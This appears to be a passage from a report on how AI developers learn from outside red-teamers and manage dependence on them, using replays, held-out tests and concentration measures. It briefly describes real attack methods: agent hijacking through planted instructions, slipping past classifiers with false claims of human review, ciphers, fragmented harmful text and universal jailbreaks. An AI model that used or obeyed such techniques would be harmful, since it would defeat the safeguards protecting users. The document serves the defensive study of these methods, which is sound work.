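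An AI company could copy most of this. Suppose a specialist got its browsing assistant to email a fake invoice. Before the specialist replays the attack for staff, the engineers who run the company's filters write down what the filters recorded. The specialist then goes through the conversation, pausing before each turn to ask staff what they would try next, and the engineers compare the attack with the filter scores. Because the model may answer differently the second time, the group reruns each important turn several times from the saved conversation.

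Some of the ECB's smaller rules are worth copying too. Testers should ideally leave their tools and access in place until the exercises are over. An AI company should likewise keep the test environment and the tested build, because staff can't replay an attack on a deleted model. The ECB also warns that defenders may find it hard to switch from defending to cooperating. It asks testers to explain their tactics clearly and acknowledge what the bank did well.

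The defenders' report and the replay have the same ten-week deadline, so defenders who use all ten weeks leave no time for a replay based on their finished report. Ten weeks is also too long for AI, because a company may have replaced the model by then. After a three-week engagement, the replay should take place within a few days. The ECB bases its guidance on experience from many earlier tests, but it doesn't report how much defenders learn from a replay.

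### Turning findings into automated tests

Outside experts' findings are more useful if staff can turn them into tests to rerun on every new model. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3. Open-ended testing had exposed gaps in the defences against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts from those the testers had written in selected areas. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that writes requests for DALL·E 3 refused or adequately rewrote the prompts that violated policy.

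Staff can also learn what to measure from an expert's discovery. Testers found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, which writes data as ordinary letters and numbers. OpenAI then studied whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it. Testers of GPT-4o, which can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built tests that detect when the model departs from its approved voice. It also used the testers' varied voices and accents to check the model's abilities and refusals across different speakers.

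The white paper gives no error rate for the DALL·E 3 classifier, so readers can't tell how closely it matched the experts. A company building its own *grader*, a program that marks a model's answers, should measure how often it agrees with experts on answers that weren't used to build it. Even if the grader agrees with an expert on all 40 answers in a sample, the true rate of disagreement could be about 7%, or about 700 wrong marks in 10,000 answers.

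Generating more prompts doesn't solve the problem, because variants of one idea tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians have a formula for this:

Effective number of tests = total tests ÷ (1 + (variants per seed − 1) × correlation)

Suppose a model turns 20 expert prompts into 1,000 tests, 50 from each, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of independent tests is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 39. More variants of the same prompts barely help, because that number cannot exceed 40. Ten new ideas from a specialist would add more than another 10,000 variants.

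A grader also leaves out the expert's doubts. A psychiatrist might say that a reply is probably harmless but would be worrying if the user had mentioned a previous suicide attempt. If the grader records only "safe", that condition is lost. The grader also applies one expert's standard to every answer it grades, including answers that other psychiatrists would judge differently and kinds of answers the expert never saw.

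Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge their outputs. A grader that staff built from judgements of last year's clumsy biology answers may therefore fail on subtler answers from newer models. Staff should keep the expert's reasons with each label, let the grader answer "unsure", and have a person read those cases. They should also pay a specialist to mark a fresh sample after each major model change.

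### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned from government institutes

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of joint work with US CAISI and UK AISI. Both describe long collaborations in which the institutes got much deeper access than ordinary customers get.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that US CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on someone's behalf. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the agent follows. The combined attack worked about half the time and, in some circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one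 business day.

OpenAI's security staff could learn from the CAISI team, which had expertise in both software security and model manipulation, to assess the two together. Two flaws that seem harmless to a software specialist may be dangerous once someone also knows how to manipulate the model. A company that sends ordinary software bugs to one team and jailbreaks to another could miss the combination.

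UK AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025. The teams met roughly once a week. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would attack again. More than a dozen detailed reports led OpenAI to change the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. In some configurations, harmful material had been able to enter or leave without triggering moderation.

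Anthropic describes a similar process in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers got past early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also hid requests in ciphers and split harmful text into harmless-looking fragments. Anthropic patched the false-review weakness. But when the testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness.

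The restructuring is better evidence of learning than the one-day repair, since engineers can fix a vulnerability without understanding what caused it. Anthropic also says the institutes helped it see where its threat models needed more evidence.

Both companies concluded that sustained work is more useful than a single test. Anthropic gave testers its safeguard designs, records of known weaknesses and live classifier scores, and says this helped them find complex faults. The companies learned from the institutes, and the institutes became more familiar with the companies' assumptions. A company that can afford it should therefore keep one outside group that hasn't been given this information.

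The companies wrote these accounts themselves and praised their partners in them. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, which is useful because the institute had no product to sell. The accounts show repairs and some changes in approach, but they don't show how much skill staff gained, because neither company says whether its staff could later find similar faults without help.

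### Testing whether staff have learned

The number of training sessions or documents shows how much a company offered its staff, but little about what they can do. An employee can attend every session without attacking a model, and a supplier can deliver the required number of guides even if they aren't useful. A document has proved useful when an employee who never met the specialist can work from it.

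A better check is to ask staff to reproduce old findings. In a hypothetical test, the core team receives 20 past findings without the specialist's notes. Each describes the harm and identifies the build but leaves out the prompts. The company has kept the old builds, and nobody taking the test has worked on these findings. Staff reproduce 13 of them in one week.

| Type of finding | Given to staff | Reproduced |
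|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | 8 | 7 |
| Hidden instructions in web pages | 6 | 5 |
| Harmful replies to users in distress | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 13 |

The total of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%, so it gives only a rough idea of the team's ability. The breakdown is more useful, despite its even smaller samples, because it suggests that staff learned to attack the assistant's tools but learned very little from the psychiatrist.

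The company also needs to know how staff performed before the specialists arrived. If they had already reproduced 12 of 20 comparable findings, a score of 13 would be no evidence of learning, but it would be strong evidence if they had reproduced only four. Speed matters too, because a team that needs a week to do what a specialist does in a morning may not be ready for a launch.

Knowing that a fault exists makes it much easier to find, so a quarter later staff test a new model without a list of faults. A specialist tests the same model separately and finds 12 serious faults. Staff find nine, six of which the specialist also found. A second specialist, who doesn't know who found what, judges the staff's findings to be as serious as the rest. The company can reasonably let staff lead the next test of this kind, while still buying help with what they missed.

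If staff had found only two faults, the company would have needed the specialist's parallel test to tell whether the staff's skills were weak or the model was safer.

### What should stay with the specialist

Some findings, such as a missing step in making a toxin, are too dangerous to share widely for training. Most staff need to know only the severity, the affected build and the fix. If the company must be able to retest a finding, one or two vetted employees can learn the details. The others can practise on harmless material, for example by judging whether a model has given a complete protocol for growing baker's yeast. This teaches them to spot gaps in a protocol but not to tell which gaps matter in a weapon, so the company still needs the specialist for the final judgement.

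A supplier may also want to protect the attack tools it sells to other clients, and teaching a client to work without it reduces its future sales. The contract settles who owns what, but goodwill affects how much a specialist explains. The supplier loses less by sharing its knowledge if the client pays separately for teaching and promises it some later work, such as marking new samples.

Test cases create the hardest conflict because staff need to study them, but developers could also train on them. Even if nobody deliberately trains on them, engineers who read the failures will adjust the filters until those particular failures disappear, so the next score will partly reflect familiarity with the test.

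OpenAI's work with UK AISI involved both sides of this conflict. OpenAI improved its monitoring by testing it against a set of universal jailbreaks the institute had found. This was a sensible way to strengthen the monitors, but a good score on the same set would be weak evidence of how well they handle new attacks. The institute's later attempts are better evidence. Towards the end, new universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings during development that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

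The separate set that a firm holds back under its contract is a *held-out test*. Suppose a firm writes 400 harmful requests, gives a random 200 to the developer and keeps the rest. The model at first refuses 70% of each set. After several weeks of fixes, it refuses 96% of the shared requests and 78% of the held-out ones. The safeguards have probably improved somewhat, but the 18-point gap suggests that much of the gain on the shared set came from fitting those requests. With sets of this size, the 95% interval for the gap is about 12 to 24 percentage points.

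The company can still use the shared set to teach staff, and can add old held-out tests once the firm has replaced them. The firm should report only overall results on the current held-out set, not individual failures. It should also limit how often the company can ask for a score, since each score helps engineers decide which changes to keep. If a held-out request exposes a severe danger, the firm has to disclose the request so that engineers can fix the fault, and the firm then has to write a replacement.

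Core-team staff can learn to write such tests themselves, without needing the supplier's current questions, and can keep their tests hidden from the engineers who train the model. But they share an employer and a launch date with those engineers, so a customer or regulator may reasonably give more weight to tests that an outside firm holds.

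## Dependence on outside specialists: signs, evidence and remedies

However much the core team learns, it will probably keep buying some outside work, either because it needs an independent result or because the skill is rare. Relying on a supplier becomes a problem when the company couldn't cope if that supplier made a serious mistake, doubled its price or closed. Managers can easily miss this dependence as it develops, because nothing goes wrong while the supplier does its job well.

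### Four kinds of dependence

A company depends on a supplier if its own staff can't do the work, can't judge it, or couldn't find another supplier in time. Less obviously, managers also depend on a supplier when they defer to its report on a decision they should make themselves.

| Kind of dependence | A sign that someone can observe |
|---|---|
| Staff can't do the work | They have to call the supplier whenever someone wants an old test rerun |
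| Staff can't judge the work | In a year of reports, they have never rejected a finding, changed a severity rating or questioned a method |
| The company can't replace the supplier in time | No other firm has passed vetting, or a new one would need longer to start than the time left before the next launch |
| Managers treat the report as the decision | The release record cites the outside report but contains no employee's own reasons |

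These signs justify a closer look but don't prove dependence. A year without a rejected finding might mean the supplier is excellent. To find out, a manager could pick one finding and ask a staff member why it deserves its rating.

A company can often manage if it depends on outside specialists in only one way. For example, it may have nobody who can write a pathogen test, but employ a biologist who can recognise a bad one and have a second firm ready to start. Being unable to judge the work is probably the worst kind of dependence, because the company can't tell whether a new supplier is better than the old one.

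Even a highly skilled team can rely on an outside report instead of deciding for itself whether a risk is acceptable. In *Conned*, a review of a book about management consultants, Davies observes that companies use consultants as scapegoats for decisions they would rather not take responsibility for. A launch team faces a similar temptation, because if the product later hurts someone, it is easier to say "an outside firm tested it" than "we thought the risk was acceptable".

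### When one defect spoils several tests

Suppose a company runs four tests before a launch, each in its own environment, and each environment has a 5% chance of a serious defect. These figures are invented. If the defects occur independently:

Chance that at least one test is spoiled = 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

Chance that all four are spoiled = 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0006%, or 1 in 160,000

If all four tests share one environment with the same 5% chance of a defect, a defect spoils all of them. Sharing lowers the chance of spoiling at least one test to 5%, but raises the chance of spoiling all four to 5%.

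Real arrangements often fall between these two. Four firms might run separate environments that all download software from the same server. Suppose that server has a 2% chance of a defect, and each environment has enough faults of its own that its total risk is again 5%.

| Arrangement | At least one test spoiled | All four spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate environments | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| Four environments that share one server | 13.5% | 2.0% |
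| One shared environment | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The shared server makes a total failure about 3,200 times as likely, although most of each environment's risk still comes from its own faults. A company that hires four firms as a safeguard should therefore check what they have in common.

The relevant column depends on which outcome the company wants to avoid. If it needs at least one sound result before deciding on a launch, the risk that matters is losing all four, and separate environments are far better. They also make a defect easier to notice, because one strange result stands out beside three ordinary ones. In a shared environment, four wrong results may seem to confirm one another.

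If the main fear is that a model will escape and damage someone's system, the chance of at least one defect matters more. That chance is 5% with sharing and 18.5% without it. But a defect in the shared environment affects four tests at once, so the average number of spoiled tests is the same in the first and last rows, at 0.2 per launch. If four escapes would do four times the damage of one, sharing doesn't reduce the expected harm. It does so only if the first escape causes most of the damage.

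Sharing an environment can also free up money for better inspection. If four teams pooled their budgets and cut the shared environment's risk from 5% to 2%, the expected number of spoiled tests would fall from 0.2 to 0.08. There would still be a 2% chance of spoiling all four tests at once. A company could reasonably accept that risk for hacking tests, where containment is expensive, and run one cheaper test in a separate environment as a check.

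The same arithmetic applies to several companies that use one supplier, as in the Irregular incidents.

### Measuring dependence

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the *Herfindahl index*, which is the sum of the squared market shares. A company can use it for its own suppliers. If three firms do 60%, 25% and 15% of the outside work:

0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445

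The index is 1 when one firm does all the work and 0.333 when three firms share it equally. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers, which is about 2.2 here, so the third firm adds little variety.

The index leaves out how hard each firm would be to replace and how much of the work staff could do without it. In this invented example, the company launches a product every 12 weeks.

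| Firm and its work | Share of outside work | Time to replace it | Tests staff can rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: jailbreaks | 60% | 6 weeks | 45 of 50 |
| B: hacking environments | 25% | 20 weeks | 4 of 20 |
| C: biology | 15% | 30 weeks | 0 of 10 |

Replacement time runs from the day the old firm stops to the day a new one delivers a usable result. To replace firm B, the company might need 3 weeks to find candidates, 6 to vet them and 5 to agree a contract, and the new firm might need 6 more to learn the system. A test counts as rerunnable by staff only if they have recently rerun it without help and got a result close to the supplier's.

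The company depends most on firm C, even though C does the least work. Firm A does the most, but the company could replace it before the next launch, and staff can already rerun 90% of its tests. The overall figure of 49 tests in 80, or 61%, also hides the dependence on C, so the company should calculate every measure separately for each field. In biology, for example, its Herfindahl index is 1, the highest possible value.

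The organisation should also check whether its suppliers depend on one another. If firm B rents its machines from firm A, then A's equipment supports 85% of the work and the index for equipment is 0.745. The same calculation applies if A buys B. Nobody has shown what value of the index is dangerous for a red team, so it is mainly useful for tracking changes from year to year.

### Does buying expertise lead to more buying?

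The best measurements come from English hospitals that hired management consultants. *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) used the accounts of National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run the hospitals. It drew on 495 yearly records, covering 120 to 128 trusts a year from 2009/10 to 2012/13. The average trust spent about £1.2 million a year on consultants.

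After allowing for differences such as size and patient numbers, the researchers found that each extra pound a trust spent in one year predicted 52 to 59 pence of extra spending the next. They call this "demand inflation" and draw on an older theory that clients become addicted to advice. In this theory, consultants make anxious managers feel in control, but the feeling fades when the consultants leave and new questions arise.

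The figures are better evidence that reliance on consultants persists than that it grows. If one trust spent £1 million more on consultants last year than an otherwise similar trust, the model predicts that it will spend £520,000 to £590,000 more this year and about £270,000 to £350,000 more the year after. For the gap to grow, each extra pound would have to lead to more than a pound of extra spending the next year. Consultancy spending across the NHS roughly doubled between 2010 and 2014, but the model controls for year-to-year changes that affected every trust.

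Even the habit could have another explanation. Some trusts may have had complicated buildings, ambitious executives or other lasting features that the researchers couldn't measure, and these would have kept spending high every year whether or not consultants encouraged it.

Trusts that spent more on consultants were also less efficient. Among those that outsourced heavily and had a certain type of private finance contract, each £550,000 spent on consultants was associated with a 1% worse score on an index of treatment costs. In a response printed with Sturdy and Kirkpatrick's *Management consultants in healthcare do more harm than good*, the consultancies' trade body objected that struggling hospitals are more likely to seek advice. The researchers had tested for this and found that earlier inefficiency didn't significantly predict later spending on consultants. That weakens the objection,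 though they accept that their results don't prove causation.

### Do outside experts push out staff?

The same research team found evidence against the more dramatic claim that organisations which hire consultants "hollow out" their own management. *Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) covers about 125 hospital trusts a year from 2008/09 to 2013/14. Average spending on consultants almost tripled, but higher spending didn't lead to fewer managers.

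Trusts with more managers in relation to their workforce spent more on consultants. This result was significant only at the 10% level in the main regression, but at the 1% level in a second regression that also tested whether spending affected the number of managers. The results showed more consistently that trusts spent less on outside consultants where a larger share of their managers did internal consulting, such as planning and designing changes. In the main regression, a rise of one percentage point in that share was associated with about 4% less spending. For an average trust, with around 90 managers, one percentage point is roughly one person. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe the change as one more such manager for every ten, which doesn't match their own table.

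It is uncertain whether a company can reduce dependence by hiring a few in-house specialists. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used *instrumental variables*, which are factors that should affect spending only through the number or type of managers. One of these was the previous year's consultancy spending. But their earlier study had found that past spending predicts current spending, so this instrument may affect current spending directly.

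The other reason is their suggested explanation for the result, that internal consultants may see outsiders as rivals and keep them out. This might save a hospital money, but an AI company's core team could exclude its best critics in the same way.

The study also counted managers but didn't measure their skills. A hospital could keep the same number of managers while they slowly forgot how to plan a project, and the data would show no hollowing out.

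Mazzucato and Collington worry about this gradual loss of skill in *The Big Con*, the 2023 book that Davies reviewed. They argue that the more governments and businesses outsource, the less they know how to do, because they lose the chance to learn by doing, and that eventually they can't direct their contractors either. Their examples include a British transport department that couldn't run a tender and a Danish tax agency that couldn't update its own computer systems.

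Cases like these show that organisations can lose the ability to do important work, but not how often it happens. *Book review* (2026), a post on an economics blog, criticises the book for never estimating what the lost ability costs. It also describes the remedies as thin, and suggests that a department told to develop a new vision for itself would probably hire a consultancy to write it. Davies is more sympathetic to the book, but writes that consultants who merely repeat what employees already knew are still useful to a company whose executives weren't listening. He also cites Estonia's digital government, where a capable public body used outside experts to move faster.

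### How far this applies to AI testing

Red teaming and consulting are both what economists call *credence goods*, services whose quality the buyer can't easily judge even after using them, and this similarity matters most for dependence. A red-team report that lists few flaws may mean that the model is safe or that the testers were poor, and a nervous product manager may order another test in either case. Sturdy and colleagues cite studies that put repeat business at 50% to 70% of consulting firms' projects.

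But a red team's findings are easier to check than advice on strategy. Staff can try to reproduce a jailbreak the same afternoon, whereas a hospital may wait years to learn whether a reorganisation worked. AI companies also have a good reason to buy outside tests repeatedly, because every new model needs testing. A regression like the one for hospitals would therefore show persistent spending even at a company that used outside specialists sensibly.

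The cost results apply least well to AI red teaming. An outside red team that finds a serious flaw may delay a launch and raise costs, which would count as inefficiency on a measure like the one used for the hospitals. The data are also more than ten years old and come from one country's public hospitals. The NHS studies are a reason to watch for habitual buying and to keep specialists on staff who can question a supplier, but not to cut outside testing.

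### When a supplier changes hands

A company may suddenly lose a supplier because someone else buys it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and also tests their models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run its new AI laboratory. Within days Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with it. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, but said it had started doing so before the deal.

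Rivals had reason to leave because a data supplier learns what its clients are trying to teach their models. A red-teaming firm may hold more sensitive information about how those models fail. Google and OpenAI could move quickly because they had other suppliers. A small developer that needed 20 weeks to replace its supplier might have had to choose between delaying a launch and sending its unreleased model to a firm partly owned by a competitor.

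Many contracts let a client leave after a "change of control", which lawyers often define as the sale of more than half of a company. A purchase of 49% might not qualify, so an exit clause should also cover a minority investment by a competitor and the departure of named senior people.

Security companies have bought several firms that test AI systems. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera later that year. These buyers don't compete with AI developers as Meta does, but they sell security products. A tester whose parent company sells filters has a reason to concentrate on flaws that filters can fix. Kirkpatrick and colleagues write that consultants may similarly define a client's problem to suit a product they already have.

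AI developers also buy testing companies. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose open-source software many companies use to attack their own AI applications. Users of open-source software can keep a copy of the current version, so they are better protected than clients of a closed service. They still depend on OpenAI for improvements unless someone else takes over development.

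After any such purchase, a client should ask who can now see its results, whether the same people will do the testing, and which other suppliers belong to the same owner. In the example above, if one buyer took over firms B and C, the Herfindahl index would rise from 0.445 to 0.52 even if every contract stayed the same.

### Evaluators depend on companies too

An evaluator needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and often needs the developer's money or equipment too. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year and believes that a harsh report has a 10% chance of losing it a client. If the client provides 5% of its income, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the client provides 60%, the expected loss is $120,000 a year, whereas softening a paragraph adds no expense to the evaluator's accounts.

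The Herfindahl index can also measure an evaluator's dependence on its clients. An evaluator with four clients that pay equal amounts has a seemingly safe index of 0.25. This can understate its dependence if all four are AI developers that talk to one another, because a reputation for being difficult could lose it several clients at once. Income from governments, foundations or insurers would reduce this risk more than adding a fifth developer.

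Even METR, which takes no fee for its risk assessments, needed OpenAI's records and free credits to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Where testing is voluntary, government institutes also depend on a developer's cooperation, though not on its money.

Davies reports that when governments try to spend less on consultants, consulting firms often offer cheap or unpaid work to keep their access. Mazzucato and Collington therefore want public bodies to pay commercial rates and publish the fees. An AI company shouldn't apply that rule to an evaluator that declines payment to protect its independence, but it should ask any unpaid tester what the tester gains instead, such as publicity, data or an early look at a rival's model.

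Mutual dependence can be worse than one-sided dependence. If a developer has no other biology tester and the tester has no other large client, an open quarrel would hurt both. Each then has a reason to settle disagreements privately, and the public may never hear of them.

### The case for depending on specialists

Specialisation inevitably creates some dependence. A firm that attacks models from ten developers will see tricks that no single developer's staff would meet, and can spread the cost of a good tool across ten clients. Sturdy and colleagues make the same argument for consultants, who should be most efficient when many clients need similar knowledge. Their hospital data contradicted it even for fairly standard advice, but those hospitals were buying help with outsourcing and finance, which differs from searching for hidden faults.

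A company might also have too little outside testing without realising it. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations. Microsoft argues that no internal team can fully reproduce the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge needed to find many of the most serious failures. It compares AI with ordinary computer security, where independent researchers routinely find flaws that the makers missed. Although Microsoft was announcing its own programme and gives no figures, the comparison is fair.

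Measures of dependence can mislead a company. A developer that uses no outside testers would score perfectly, because it has no supplier to replace and its staff can rerun every test it has, but nobody independent has examined its product. Managers with a target for reducing dependence could meet it by cancelling the tests most likely to embarrass them.

For most developers, untested products are probably a greater danger than over-reliance on outside specialists, because a missed flaw can hurt users while over-reliance mainly hurts the company. But over-reliance also puts users at risk when the company can no longer judge the specialists' work, since a test that nobody there understands protects users very little. A company should first set a minimum amount of independent testing, then reduce its dependence without going below that minimum.

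### Remedies and what they cost

The costs below are illustrations that use the same daily rates as before, $5,000 for a specialist and $1,800 for an employee.

| Remedy | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | 10 specialist days a year to learn the system and stay current, and 5 staff days to brief and check the firm | $59,000 a year |
| Rotation | The same 15 days of learning and briefing at each change, every three years | About $20,000 a year |
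| Staff-run drill | Four employees for five days | $36,000 |
| Exit test | A second firm for eight days and two employees for four days | $54,400 |

**Second suppliers.** A second supplier mainly shortens the time it takes to replace the first. If the company has already found, vetted and contracted another firm for hacking tests, it could cut the 20 weeks in the example to a few. The second firm needs regular paid work, perhaps one engagement in five, or its best people will be busy elsewhere when needed. Using a second firm also means that more outsiders know about unreleased models. For a dangerous biology test, this exposure may outweigh the benefit, and the company might do better to have staff learn more of the work. A second supplier also offers little protection if it rents its machines from the first.

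Rotating suppliers brings in people who haven't grown used to the product's oddities, but it also makes results hard to compare. If the new firm finds twice as many flaws, the model may be worse or the firm may be better. Having both firms test the same release once would help show which, though it would double the bill for that release. Companies shouldn't change suppliers in every field in the same year, because staff would then have nobody experienced to turn to.

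Busy managers may not follow a rule on rotation. Sturdy and colleagues report that organisations often get around their purchasing rules, and that lists of approved suppliers can make repeat business routine. They doubt that better procurement alone would solve the problem and favour stronger internal expertise.

**Staff-run drills.** In a drill, the company acts for a week as if the supplier had disappeared. Staff run the most important tests and write the advice on release without contacting the supplier. Unlike training, a drill aims to find out what fails. Staff may discover, for example, that only the supplier has the password to the scoring system.

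A drill can test judgement as well. One employee takes 15 old findings and puts an error in three of them, naming the wrong build in one, deleting a crucial turn from another and inflating the severity of the third. Colleagues then review all 15. Catching only one of the three errors is a poor result, because a reviewer with just a 50% chance of spotting each would catch at least one about 88% of the time. The company should therefore count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many sound findings they wrongly reject.

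**Exit tests.** An exit test checks whether the handover terms in the contract would work. The company gives a second firm only the files that the first must hand over, and asks it to rerun ten tests. Suppose three fail. One needs a server that the first firm controls, another uses software that no longer exists, and the third relies on a scoring rule that nobody wrote down. The first firm can fix all three while it is still under contract and on good terms with the company.

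Davies reports a simpler precaution from Mazzucato and Collington, who suggest that no public contract should be so large that cancelling it would cause a crisis. They would also ban contracts that give one lead firm a whole area of policy and let it hire the other specialists. An AI company that lets one supplier choose all the subcontractors has a similar problem, because it loses contact with the people who do the work. Dealing directly with four specialists takes more staff time, but the company keeps a relationship with each of them.

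A large company planning to hire an outside specialist may already employ someone with the skills it needs. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* describes a 2026 study by Sturdy and his colleagues of consulting teams inside the NHS. Managers sometimes bought outside help because they didn't know that another part of the health service could provide it. A technology company might likewise find fraud investigators or speakers of a rare language in other departments. Keeping a list of such skills takes almost no effort. But colleagues from another department can't supply an independent result.

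All these remedies assume that there are other specialists to hire. Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026 to increase their number. It has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents without specifying what the researchers must produce. Some of the laboratories study how attackers could manipulate AI systems. Microsoft is also building a network of specialists who will join its own red teaming when its staff lack a language, a technical skill or knowledge of a region.

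The known sums are small. New York University's Alignment Research Group received $25,000, according to NYU (2026). If all 18 laboratories received the same amount, the total would be $450,000, a little more than the yearly cost of one specialist in the earlier example. Money on that scale can pay for computing time or part of a student's research, but not for a new testing firm.

Unrestricted gifts protect researchers better than project fees do, because Microsoft can't withhold a final payment over an unwelcome result. It can still decide whom to support next year, and a laboratory that hopes for another gift may keep that in mind. The two parts of the alliance also affect dependence differently, since specialists in Microsoft's network add to its capacity, while students trained in the laboratories may later work for anyone, including Microsoft's competitors.

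That makes the laboratories more useful to the field, but it also makes it harder for any one company to justify funding them. A developer that needs a second biology tester by spring will get more from paying a second firm to learn its system. Widening the pool of specialists takes years, and developers, governments and foundations would all have to pay for people whom someone else may hire.
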